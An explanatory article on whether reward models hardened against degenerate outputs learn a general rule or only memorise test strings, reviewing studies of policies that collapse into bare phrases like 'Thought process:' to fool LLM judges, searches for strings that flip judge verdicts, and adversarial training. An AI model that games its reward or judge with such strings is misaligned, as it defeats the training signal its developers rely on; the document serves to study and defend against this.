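# Has a reward model learned to penalise degenerate outputs, or only memorised the test strings?

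## Reward models, degenerate outputs and what memorising would mean

A reward model is a machine learning model that rates another model's outputs to provide a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a language model (the policy) produces answers, the reward model scores each one, and training shifts the policy towards the kinds of answer that scored higher. This only helps if good answers get the high scores, and sometimes degenerate outputs get them instead. A degenerate output has no useful content for the prompt, such as an empty string or a phrase repeated without end. Developers often respond by hardening the reward model, which means collecting such outputs, labelling them as bad and training the reward model further on them. If the reward model then rejects those outputs, it may have learned what is wrong with them, or it may only have memorised those particular strings.

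In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that shows why anyone would want such a repair. They trained a policy, the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions from a public collection called WebInstructSub. A much larger model of the same series, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, provided the reward by judging whether the policy's answer matched a reference answer. During the run, the answers shortened sharply to under 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The policy had stopped answering questions and produced only phrases that introduce an answer, such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step."

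After training, Zhao and colleagues gave the policy about 5,000 new questions from the same collection. "Thought Process:" made up 94.26% of the answers, and the thirteen phrases they tallied made up more than 99%. The larger model judged about 90% of these answers correct, though none should have passed, because a bare opening phrase contains no answer. The run would therefore have looked successful to anyone who watched only the reward. A policy's collapse is the point at which it emits degenerate outputs for most prompts.

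### Scores and verdicts

Reward models come in two kinds, and "rejecting" a string means something different for each. A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer. A judge is a language model that the developer prompts for a verdict, here usually yes or no. The reward model in the collapsed run was a judge.

The usual way to train a scalar reward model is on comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They then took a language model that could already summarise, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it on these choices. For one comparison, the quantity that training tries to make small is

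$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer that the person preferred, y_l the answer that lost, and r the model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Behind the formula stands the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests between pairs, in which the chance that one side wins depends only on the difference between two strengths. With equal scores the predicted chance is 0.5 and the loss about 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 1.5 points higher, the chance rises to 0.82 and the loss drops to 0.20.

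The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a comparison. Suppose we add a number c(x) to every score a trained reward model gives for prompt x, where c(x) can differ between prompts. Both scores in each comparison change by the same amount, so the loss stays the same. The comparisons therefore carry no information about c(x), and the labels don't fix the overall level of each prompt's scores. Stiennon and colleagues shift all the scores by one constant so that the reference summaries average zero, which fixes the average over the dataset but not the level for any single prompt.

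The floating level does no harm when the scores train a policy. In an earlier project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had the policy maximise the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The size of the penalty depends on a coefficient β and on how much more probable the trained policy makes an answer than the original model did. For a reward r, the ideal policy then has the form

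$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where ρ is the original model. Adding c(x) multiplies the weight of every possible answer to x by the same factor, which disappears once the probabilities have to sum to one.

The floating level does matter when testing the reward model. Suppose that on prompt A a good answer scores 2.0 and an empty string 0.5, while on prompt B the good answer scores −1.0 and the empty string −2.5. The gap is 1.5 both times, so the model separates good from empty equally well on both prompts. A tester who counts any score above zero as acceptance would report that the model accepts an empty string on A and rejects a good answer on B. Similarly, a two-point fall in an empty string's score after hardening means little if good answers to the same prompts also fell by two points. The useful measure is therefore the gap between the degenerate output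 and a good answer to the same prompt.

Judges avoid this problem because they output a decision. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, the judge receives a question, a response and a reference answer, and outputs either YES, which gives the policy a reward of 1, or NO, which gives a reward of 0. A developer can prompt an off-the-shelf language model to act as the judge, or fine-tune one on examples labelled with the correct verdict, which makes the correct word more probable. The signal is coarser than a score, since a YES that was nearly a NO gives the same reward as a confident YES.

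Clear instructions do not always stop a judge from accepting degenerate responses. In their later tests, Zhao and colleagues told general-purpose judges to output NO whenever a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. On a plain reading, that instruction covers a response consisting only of "Thought process:". Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct still accepted this response for 90.9% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

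### Families of degenerate output

Degenerate outputs fall into families by shared fault or cause. The examples below are all responses to the prompt "What is 17 × 6?"

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Empty | nothing, or a single space |
| Punctuation only | : |
| Opening phrase only | Let's solve this problem step by step. |
| Repetition loop | The answer is the answer is the answer is the answer is … |
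| Random tokens | lantern seventeen of prising Tuesday the the |
| Copied prompt | What is 17 × 6? |
| Leaked chat-template text | the marker that opens a user's turn, then an invented next question |

The last family involves the special markers in a chat model's input. The model receives a conversation as one long string, and the markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. They are part of the format and should not appear in the text of an answer.

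The families overlap, since a long row of full stops is both punctuation and a loop. More importantly, none of the strings is bad in itself. A colon is the correct answer when the prompt asks which punctuation mark often introduces a list. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that discourages repetition while a model writes, and lists a similar case among the method's limitations, where a user may ask for the letter "a" a hundred times. A reward model that has learned what makes an output degenerate has to take the prompt into account.

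Random tokens appeared early in work on training from human feedback. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues ran a trial in which a classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced human judgement and scored how positive a text was. When they left out the penalty for moving away from the original model, the policy continued every story excerpt printed in the paper with the same string, which begins "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. It produced a scalar score, but it had learned from labelled reviews rather than from comparisons between answers.

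The same project also produced a milder form of prompt copying. Policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 human labels copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. These summaries were not degenerate, since a copied sentence can still inform the reader, and most of the summaries the researchers checked were accurate. Labellers also liked them. The reward model had learned what the labellers preferred, which was not quite what the researchers wanted.

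A year later, Stiennon and colleagues studied how the damage builds up by training a range of policies against one scalar reward model with progressively weaker penalties. They then asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse while their predicted quality stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

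Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) report near-empty outputs and loops in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They trained a summariser with a classifier that scored whether a summary was faithful to its source articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the summaries had two tokens or fewer, and a summary that short can avoid false claims by saying almost nothing. In a translation experiment, they used BLEURT, a learned metric whose training data contained very few repetitive texts. BLEURT did not penalise loops in translations of long passages. Translations in which over 40% of the three-word sequences were repeats averaged 42.7, against 42.3 for those with little repetition.

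Language models can fall into loops without a faulty reward model. Ginart and colleagues reported in 2025 that open reasoning models (models that write out long chains of intermediate steps) tend to loop when the software always picks the most probable next token. With the two standard penalties against repetition, the rate of such loops still reached 4% or more. One of these penalties grows each time a token appears, so the model can repeat one token until the penalty is too high and then start repeating another. The paper also reports that even frontier models fell into loops in deployed products, including the code editor Cursor. A reward model can therefore be given looping outputs to score before any training has pushed the policy towards them.

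### Three explanations for a passed test

Suppose a developer trains a judge to reject five strings: a single space, a colon, "Solution", "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." Afterwards the judge rejects all five. At least three different changes inside the judge could explain this.

The model may have stored the strings, and now outputs NO whenever it is given one. It may have learned a shortcut, a surface rule that gives the right verdict on the test for the wrong reason. "Reject anything under ten words" would work, since the longest of the five strings has seven. Or it may have learned to recognise the fault, which is that none of these strings offers an answer to the question. Three toy judges, each of which rejects outputs by one of these rules and accepts everything else, would behave as follows on the prompt "What is 17 × 6?"

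| Output | Stored strings | Under ten words | No answer offered | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a single space) | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| : | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| Solution | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| Thought process: | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| Let's solve this problem step by step. | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| Answer: | YES | NO | NO | NO |
| 102 | YES | NO | YES | YES |
| "The answer is", fifty times over | YES | YES | NO | NO |

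The three columns are identical on the five test strings, and testing on a thousand more arithmetic questions would not separate them either. They differ only on outputs outside the test. The judge that stored the strings accepts an opening phrase it has not seen before. The judge with the length rule rejects the correct answer "102" and accepts a loop of 150 words. In training, the first judge would let the policy collapse into the new phrase, while the second would push the policy towards padding and still allow long loops.

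Pang and colleagues deliberately produced a shortcut of this sort with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. They trained a classifier to tell valid grids from invalid ones, on data in which 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated number among the last nine cells. The classifier reached 99.9% accuracy on test data of the same kind, but it did so by looking for those repeats, which had little to do with whether the whole grid was valid. When they used its output as the reward for a policy that filled in grids, the policy mostly avoided repeats in the last nine cells. The grids without repeats there earned an average reward above 0.98, but 92.8% of them were wrong.

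A real reward model can do all three things at once, in different proportions for different strings. From here on, "memorisation" means the part of a drop in a string's score that occurs only because that string was in the training data. For example, if hardening lowers the score of "Solution" by 3.5 points relative to a good answer, but would have lowered it by 2.9 points with "Solution" left out of the data, then 0.6 points are memorisation and the other 2.9 carried over from other examples. Researchers have formal measures based on this kind of comparison. However, a small memorised part does not prove that the model recognises the fault, because a length rule also carries over to strings that were never in the data.

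### Two error rates

Results on reward models used as judges usually come as two rates. The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts as good, and the true positive rate is the share of good outputs that it accepts. A judge that accepts 3 of 20 bad outputs and 27 of 30 good ones has a false positive rate of 15% and a true positive rate of 90%.

Neither rate means much alone, since a judge that always outputs NO has a false positive rate of zero but is useless. The smallest judge that Zhao and colleagues tried, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, came close to this. It had the lowest false positive rate of its series, but its agreement with human verdicts was only 0.10, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The 72-billion-parameter version, which had accepted the empty answers, scored 0.88. Hardening adds examples whose label is always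 NO, so it could push any judge somewhat in this direction, and a report on a hardened reward model should give both rates.

Zhao and colleagues measured false positives with ten fixed strings, of which four were a blank or a punctuation mark and six were opening phrases. They paired each string with all 18,252 questions in five test sets, which gives more than 180,000 verdicts per judge. The test therefore covers many questions but only ten degenerate outputs, and four of the six phrases are the word "Solution" or its counterpart in another language. A false positive rate near zero on this test is strong evidence only about those ten strings.

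Computing either rate for a scalar reward model requires choosing a threshold, and a single threshold for all prompts can mislead because the general level of scores differs from prompt to prompt. A safer measure is the share of prompts on which the degenerate output scores higher than a good answer to the same prompt.

There are different views on how far a low error rate on known strings extends to unknown ones. The optimistic view is that a modest number of bad examples teaches a reward model a general rule against empty answers. The main evidence for it is the hardened judge that Zhao and colleagues built after the collapsed run. Another view is that no fixed list of strings can settle the question, because the outputs that matter are the ones a policy learns to produce when a developer trains it against the hardened reward model.

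## The view that a few bad examples teach a general rule

The optimistic view depends on many degenerate outputs fooling a reward model for the same reason. If so, training that corrects the problem with one kind of bad example should also correct it for other kinds. A shared reason is plausible because Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4, when instructed to judge a response by comparing it with a reference answer, sometimes solved the question itself and compared its own solution with the reference. A judge that does this hardly uses the response, so a lone colon can pass as easily as a full solution.

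They suspected that large judges tend to do this. As a partial test, they deleted the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. Averaged over the ten test strings, the false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of high-school problems. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The explanation therefore fits mathematics much better than open-ended questions. Where it fits, the judge only has to learn to check what the response contains, and one kind of bad example might be enough to teach it that.

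### The Master-RM experiment

The main evidence for this view is a pair of hardened judges, Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B, which Zhao and colleagues built after their run collapsed. They started from 160,000 ordinary training examples from an earlier paper that three of them co-wrote. Each example has a question, a reference answer, a response from a small Qwen model, and a YES or NO label from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

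Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 bad examples of a single kind to these. They drew questions at random from the same data, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which they labelled NO. One of these sentences reads "To solve the question, we start by understanding the relationship between multiples and factors." It describes the task but contains no answer. The added sentences made up one ninth of the final 180,000 examples. After checking that none of their ten test strings appeared in the training data, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for one pass through the set.

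The table gives the false positive rates in percent, averaged over the ten strings. Multi-sub RM is an earlier judge trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model on the same 160,000 ordinary examples, but without the added sentences. The untuned model is that base model before either kind of training.

| Test set | Untuned 7B model | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM-7B | Master-RM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
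| Multi-subject RLVR (factual and commonsense questions) | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| GSM8K | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MATH | 22.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of the five sets | 12.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Worst single string on any set | 31.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 | 5.4 |

The test strings were not in the training data, so memorisation cannot explain the low rates, but an overlap check could miss near copies. The policy in the collapsed run sometimes wrote "Let's solve the problem step by step.", which differs from a test string by one word, and GPT-4o-mini may have opened some of its solutions similarly.

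That doubt does not apply to the blank space and the three punctuation marks, because the added negatives were all supposed to be opening sentences, and a comma looks nothing like one. On NaturalReasoning, Multi-sub RM accepted the blank and the punctuation marks in 6.4% of cases on average, and Master-RM-7B in about 1%. For the six opening phrases, the rate fell from 4.3% to 0.6%. Both are reductions of about 85%. If the added sentences caused both reductions, training on one family of degenerate output protected the judge equally well against another, as the optimistic view predicts.

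The judge might have achieved this by rejecting too many responses. To check, five of the researchers marked 500 responses by hand and took the majority verdict as correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with these verdicts, Master-RM-7B scored 0.90, Multi-sub RM 0.91 and the untuned model 0.80. On VerifyBench, a public test for judges, Master-RM-7B was right in 94.5% of cases and Multi-sub RM in 95.0%. On the harder version, Master-RM-7B was right in 84.4% and Multi-sub RM in 82.5%. These results don't suggest that the added negatives made the judge too strict.

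The 500 responses were worked solutions, though, because the prompt required a thought process that ended in "Therefore, the answer is". A judge that rejected every short response could have done well on them. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) gave the released Master-RM-7B correct responses that consisted of the reference answer with, at most, a short lead-in such as "Thus" or "I get". In mathematics such a response is often only a few characters long. The judge accepted 99.75% of them, so it had not learned to reject every short response.

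### How much the added sentences can explain

Multi-sub RM was already hard to fool, even though its developers had added no opening sentences labelled NO. On average, the untuned model was fooled 12.6% of the time, Multi-sub RM 1.1% and Master-RM-7B 0.1%. The added sentences can therefore account for at most 1 point of the 12.5-point fall. The untuned model ran with a different prompt, so some of the other 11.5 points may be due to the prompt rather than to training. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B used the same prompt, so this does not affect the final 1-point fall.

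The last step removes about nine tenths of the remaining errors, but nearly all of that reduction comes from one test set, NaturalReasoning. Its 5,000 questions give 50,000 verdicts over the ten strings. Multi-sub RM wrongly accepted about 2,600 of these and Master-RM-7B about 370. On GSM8K and AIME, Multi-sub RM's error rate was already 0.0% for every string, so the added sentences could not lower it.

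Ordinary examples could teach a judge to reject degenerate responses if judges do tend to solve the question themselves. Suppose a response is a full solution with a wrong final answer, and the judge ignores it and compares its own correct answer with the reference. It outputs YES, the label is NO, and training corrects it. After many such corrections, the judge has to base its verdict on the response, so it will also reject a lone colon, which contains no answer. On this account, the judge does learn a general rule, but mostly from ordinary wrong answers.

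The comparison is also less controlled than it looks in the table. Zhao and colleagues compared Master-RM-7B with the finished model from the earlier paper instead of training their own copy without the 20,000 sentences, so differences in training settings may have contributed to the last point. Retraining the same base model with and without the added sentences, several times each, would isolate their effect.

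The results for the larger judge support the optimistic view less. Master-RM-32B had the same training data but accepted the test strings for an average of 3.6% of NaturalReasoning questions. It never accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step.", the only test string that, like the added negatives, is a complete sentence. But it accepted a full stop for 5.0% of the questions, a comma for 5.1%, and the Spanish word "Respuesta" for 5.4%. This pattern would fit a judge that had learned mainly to reject opening sentences. However, there is no 32-billion-parameter judge trained on the ordinary examples alone, so the effect of the added sentences at this size is unknown.

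### A re-test on newly found strings

If Master-RM has learned a general rule, it should also reject strings that nobody had thought of when Zhao and colleagues built it. They had looked for such strings by searching a collection of 1.5 million sentences and words for text similar to their three English phrases. One string they found, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K questions. However, they reported results for the new strings only on GPT-4o, not on Master-RM.

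Li and colleagues later tested Master-RM-7B on a much larger pool of strings. They prompted a language model with a question and a heading that announces the solution, took the most probable next tokens, and extended the most promising continuations one token at a time, up to seven tokens. They then put each candidate into the judge's prompt as the entire response and kept those that changed the verdict from NO to YES. These include "Case 1:", "Final Answer:" and pieces of chat-template text. Because the candidates are probable continuations, a policy could plausibly write them during training.

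The researchers ran this search against six general-purpose models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma series, and then tried the strings on specialised judges, including Master-RM-7B and Multi-sub RM. They reported the share of prompts on which at least one string in the pool succeeded. For N prompts and a pool A of strings, the rate is

$$\text{FPR}(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge accepts at least one string in } A \text{ on prompt } i\big]$$

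where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. This is much stricter than an average over strings. If a pool holds 500 strings and each fools the judge on a different 0.02% of the prompts, the average rate is 0.02% but the pool's rate is 10%. The effect is visible in the results for Llama-3.3-70B on MATH. The best single string fooled that model on 32.7% of prompts, the best 70 together on 71.0%, and the full pool of 936 on 99.85%.

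By this measure, the rates in percent for the two judges were as follows.

| Test set | Original ten strings, Multi-sub RM | Original ten strings, Master-RM-7B | New strings, Multi-sub RM | New strings, Master-RM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| MATH | 0.55 | 0.00 | 10.77 | 9.63 |
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.18 | 8.86 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 0.63 | 0.02 | 2.48 | 2.33 |

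The added sentences seem to remove almost every remaining error on the original strings, but the two judges fail at similar rates on the new ones. Master-RM-7B fails on 9.63% of the MATH prompts, and the judge without the added sentences fails on 10.77%. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large across about 11,400 prompts, so the judges probably differ, but Master-RM-7B's failure rate is only about a tenth lower.

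A separate comparison in the same paper supports the same conclusion. On a pool of 421 strings found with Llama and Gemma models, Master-RM-7B failed on 12 of 1,200 prompts (1.00%) and Multi-sub RM on 18 (1.50%), which is too few failures to tell the judges apart. When the researchers appended the new strings to a wrong answer instead of using them as the whole response, neither judge accepted any.

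These results are limited because the re-test did not include NaturalReasoning, where the added sentences had made nearly all of their difference. On the four sets it did include, Multi-sub RM had little room to improve on the original strings either. So the added sentences may help against new strings on open-ended questions, which this test would not have shown.

Some acceptances may also not be real failures. If the correct answer is 1, the string "Case 1:" contains it, and accepting that string is a smaller mistake than accepting a colon. Li and colleagues checked the pool of strings they used on Omni-Judge, a specialised judge for mathematics, and found that about 4% contained at least one of the reference answers they checked, mostly a single digit. Each prompt is tested with hundreds of strings, and accepting any one counts as a failure, so even a small share could raise the failure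 rate noticeably, probably for both judges alike. If, say, 9 points of each MATH figure came from such cases, the true failure rates would be 0.63% and 1.77%, and the added sentences would have removed nearly two thirds of the failures instead of a tenth.

However, the search never targeted Master-RM. A search that did might find strings that fool it more than 9.63% of the time.

Rates from the two papers are also hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues found that Omni-Judge accepted the ten strings in 23.4% of cases on MATH. Li and colleagues recorded 0.01% for the same strings, although their measure is stricter and should give a higher number, so the two set-ups must differ in some important way. The comparison between Master-RM-7B and Multi-sub RM is safer, because each team tested both judges itself. Li and colleagues also describe Master-RM as trained with a recipe that used the ten strings,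 whereas Zhao and colleagues had kept those strings for the test.

Both judges are still far more robust than the model they started from. Untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted at least one string on 99.88% of the MATH prompts, although those strings were found by searching against that same model. The re-test therefore supports part of the optimistic view, since training can make a judge reject many strings it has never seen. There is much less evidence that the 20,000 opening sentences caused this.

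### Adversarial training of scalar reward models

For scalar reward models, the best evidence comes from a method that searches for bad examples automatically. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy, the attacker, to write responses that one reward model overrates. Their method, Adv-RM, needs some way to tell that a high score is undeserved, and uses a second reward model for this. If r₁ is the score from the model under attack and r₂ the score from the second model, the attacker's reward for a response y to prompt x is

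$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here T(x) is the average score that the model under attack gives to the original language model's responses to the prompt. The constant C is large enough that a response scoring below T(x) always earns less than one scoring above it. The researchers tried values of λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model counts heavily. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 on the first model and −2 on the second earns the attacker a reward of 21, while one that scores 1 on both earns −9.

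Bukharin and colleagues first ran the attack on three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Human annotators then judged pairs of responses in which the reward model had scored the attacker's response higher, and agreed that this response was worse in 100% of cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The first model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, and the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle. The third overrated responses without punctuation, which are not necessarily degenerate.

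The attacks hardly transferred from one reward model to another. There was some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This is some evidence against a common cause, at least for scalar reward models, because a common cause should make the same responses work on several of them.

The hardening experiments used smaller reward models, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers paired each successful attack with an ordinary response to the same prompt that had scored above average, and labelled the attack as the worse of the two. Such pairs directly train the gap between the scores of a good and a bad answer, so it doesn't matter that the scores have no fixed baseline. The researchers added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model, added pairs made from the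 new successful attacks, and trained again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded.

The hardened model did not get worse at ordinary comparisons. It scored 84.0% on RewardBench, against 83.3% for a conventionally trained model. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as conventional training of a reward model and a policy.

### Why failure of the same attack is weak evidence

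The attack may have failed after two rounds because the reward model had few flaws left, or because the attack couldn't find those that remained. Suppose a reward model overrates copied prompts, gibberish in long texts and empty responses, and the attacker always starts from a chat model that almost never writes an empty response. The attack finds the copied prompts and the gibberish, and two rounds of training remove both flaws. The attack then fails, even though the reward model still gives empty responses high scores.

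The training data in Adv-RM came from the same attack that later failed, so its failure is roughly what one would expect whether the reward model learned a general rule or only learned to reject that attack's typical outputs. An attack with a different starting model or a different way of recognising bad responses would miss different ones. If it also failed, the case for a general rule would be much stronger. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss bad responses that both reward models overrate, and more rounds of the same search would not reliably find them.

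Their policy-training results are better evidence, because an ordinary policy is trained only to get a high score, without reference to the second reward model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against both conventional and hardened reward models, and had other models judge the responses on 128 held-out prompts. With the hardened reward model, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with the conventional one. In a second, artificial setting, a large reward model stood in for human judgement, so the researchers could measure true quality directly. There the hardened model largely prevented the policy from raising its score in ways that lowered quality, though the best quality the policy reached improved only a little. Hardening therefore protected against responses that the attacker had not supplied. The results do not show which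 kinds of response these were, or whether the policy would have produced degenerate outputs without the hardening.

A simpler method called RRM was a strong competitor in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, although training was more stable with their own method. RRM adds comparisons in which the worse response is an answer to some other prompt, so the reward model has to learn that a response should fit its prompt. Generic bad examples therefore seem to provide some of the protection, without any search for a particular model's flaws.

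In the artificial setting, about 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best final policy, and more made it worse. This modest number fits the optimistic view, but Bukharin and colleagues suspect that larger numbers did harm because the attacker's responses were too similar to one another and the reward model overfitted to them. If they are right, the variety of the bad examples matters more than their number.

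## The view that only optimisation shows what was learned

A fixed test contains only the degenerate outputs that somebody wrote or a search program found. A policy in training produces many variations on its current answers, and those that score highest become more common. Supporters of this view therefore argue that the convincing test of a hardened reward model is to train a policy against it.

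Suppose, for example, that a judge wrongly accepts one in every 10,000 of the degenerate outputs that a policy might write. A test on 1,000 of these outputs would find no failure about 90% of the time. A training run in which the policy wrote 8,000 of them would include at least one that the judge accepts about 55% of the time, and training would then make that output more likely.

The size of that push depends on the training method. In a common method called GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to each question, and the method compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

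$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here R_i is the reward for answer i, and a positive A_i makes that answer more probable. Suppose the policy writes three sensible but wrong answers, which the judge rejects, and one empty string, which it accepts. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the empty string gets an A of about 1.7 and the other three get about −0.6. On a question the policy can't solve, a single mistaken YES from the judge is enough to push the policy towards empty answers.

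### Rising reward and falling quality

In their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the decline that Stiennon and colleagues had seen under heavy optimisation. They called this decline overoptimisation. Human ratings of every policy would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained other reward models on its preferences and optimised policies against those models. As optimisation continued, the scores from these models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose to a peak and then fell.

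For policies trained by reinforcement learning, they found that the large model's score roughly followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where d measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, quality peaks at a distance of about 2.7 and is back at its starting level by about 7.4. A short test run might therefore stop while quality is still improving and miss the later fall.

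A year later, in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues examined why accuracy on ordinary data poorly predicts how a reward model behaves under optimisation. They trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models performed similarly on ordinary comparisons, but their scores diverged on the outputs of policies trained against one of them. This is called underspecification, meaning that many rules fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one a model learns. Combining several reward models reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the models shared some errors.

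Hardening has the same weakness if the added examples are consistent with several rules. Two hardened reward models could reject every test string and still disagree about the outputs a policy eventually produces. Bukharin and colleagues relied on such disagreements when they used a second reward model to detect undeserved scores.

A reward model can score random gibberish low and optimised gibberish very high. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a top-ranked scalar reward model gave random gibberish an average score of −3.42 and reference answers +17.48, but gave optimised gibberish +33.64 or more. Passing a test on random tokens alone therefore does not show that a reward model has learned a general rule against gibberish. An ordinary policy starts from fluent text and may never reach the optimised strings, so the result is better evidence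 of what the reward model has learned than of what a typical training run would produce.

### How to run the test

The tester freezes the reward model, then trains a policy against it with the settings the developer plans to use. Training is partly random, so the tester repeats the run with several seeds.

The run by Zhao and colleagues showed that reward alone cannot reveal a collapse. Output length shows a drift towards empty or very short answers, and the share of repeated word sequences shows loops, which length alone can miss. An independent quality check catches other kinds of failure. In mathematics, a program can compare each output with the known answer. For open-ended questions, the check could be a sample of human ratings or a judge from a different model series. A second reward model trained on the same data is a weaker check, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models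 share errors.

The tester also needs to define a collapse before looking at the results, because it is easy to pick a threshold afterwards that makes the hardened model look good. For example, a collapse could mean that more than half of the last 500 outputs are empty, looping or without an answer.

### Policy training against a hardened judge

Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two judges, the original Qwen3-30B-A3B and a copy hardened on strings from their search. They used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy for 500 steps on 500 problems from MATH. Each step used four questions with four answers each, so one run produced 8,000 outputs. They did ten runs with each judge, then repeated the comparison on GSM8K.

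They counted a false positive whenever the judge accepted an output that did not contain the reference answer, and called a run collapsed if it had at least 200 false positives. They also recorded the average output length over the last 30 steps.

| | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with 200 or more false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
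| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Runs that ended below 30 words per output | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Outputs that contained the correct answer | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The medians are more informative than the means, because a single GSM8K run with the original judge had 5,629 false positives. If we pair every run with the original judge with every run with the hardened one, the original judge has more false positives in about 97 of the 100 pairs on MATH and 94 on GSM8K.

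The collapse counts are weaker evidence than the error counts. If hardening had no effect, all three GSM8K collapses would still fall among the original judge's runs about 10% of the time, and all five MATH collapses would do so less than 2% of the time. The original judge's GSM8K count also depends on the threshold. It would have been four with a limit of 100 false positives and one with a limit of 300, while the hardened judge's count stays at zero under either limit. Ten clean runs are also too few to show that collapse is very rare. If a quarter of all runs collapsed, ten runs would still all be clean about 6% of the time.

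The results are less favourable on output length. Two MATH runs with the hardened judge ended below 30 words per output, and one GSM8K run ended at an average of zero words. That last policy had plainly collapsed, but a tester who tracked only the judge's mistakes would have missed it, because its 68 false positives were too few to count as collapse under the main criterion.

This run also shows the hardened judge working as intended. The last 30 steps produced 480 outputs, nearly all of them empty, and the judge accepted at most 68, so it rejected at least 85%. The policy may have stayed stuck because GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from when the judge rejects all four answers to a question. Hardening can therefore remove the reward for empty strings without helping the policy recover.

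### Whether the empty strings were really new

Most of the original judge's false positives were empty strings. Across both datasets, the original judge accepted 11,594 of them and the hardened judge accepted 74. Li and colleagues conclude that training on leaked chat-template text also protected the judge against empty strings, a different family that the policy had found by itself.

The hardening data make this less certain. Half of the 10,000 examples were labelled NO. About a third of these contained only a string from the search, another third were wrong answers taken from other questions, and the rest placed a string from the search inside a short sentence such as "So the answer is". The recipe does not list the empty string, but the most effective strings from the search, which was run on Qwen models, include a single line break, rows of wide spaces and the marker that ends a speaker's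 turn. A response containing only a line break is the same kind of output as an empty one.

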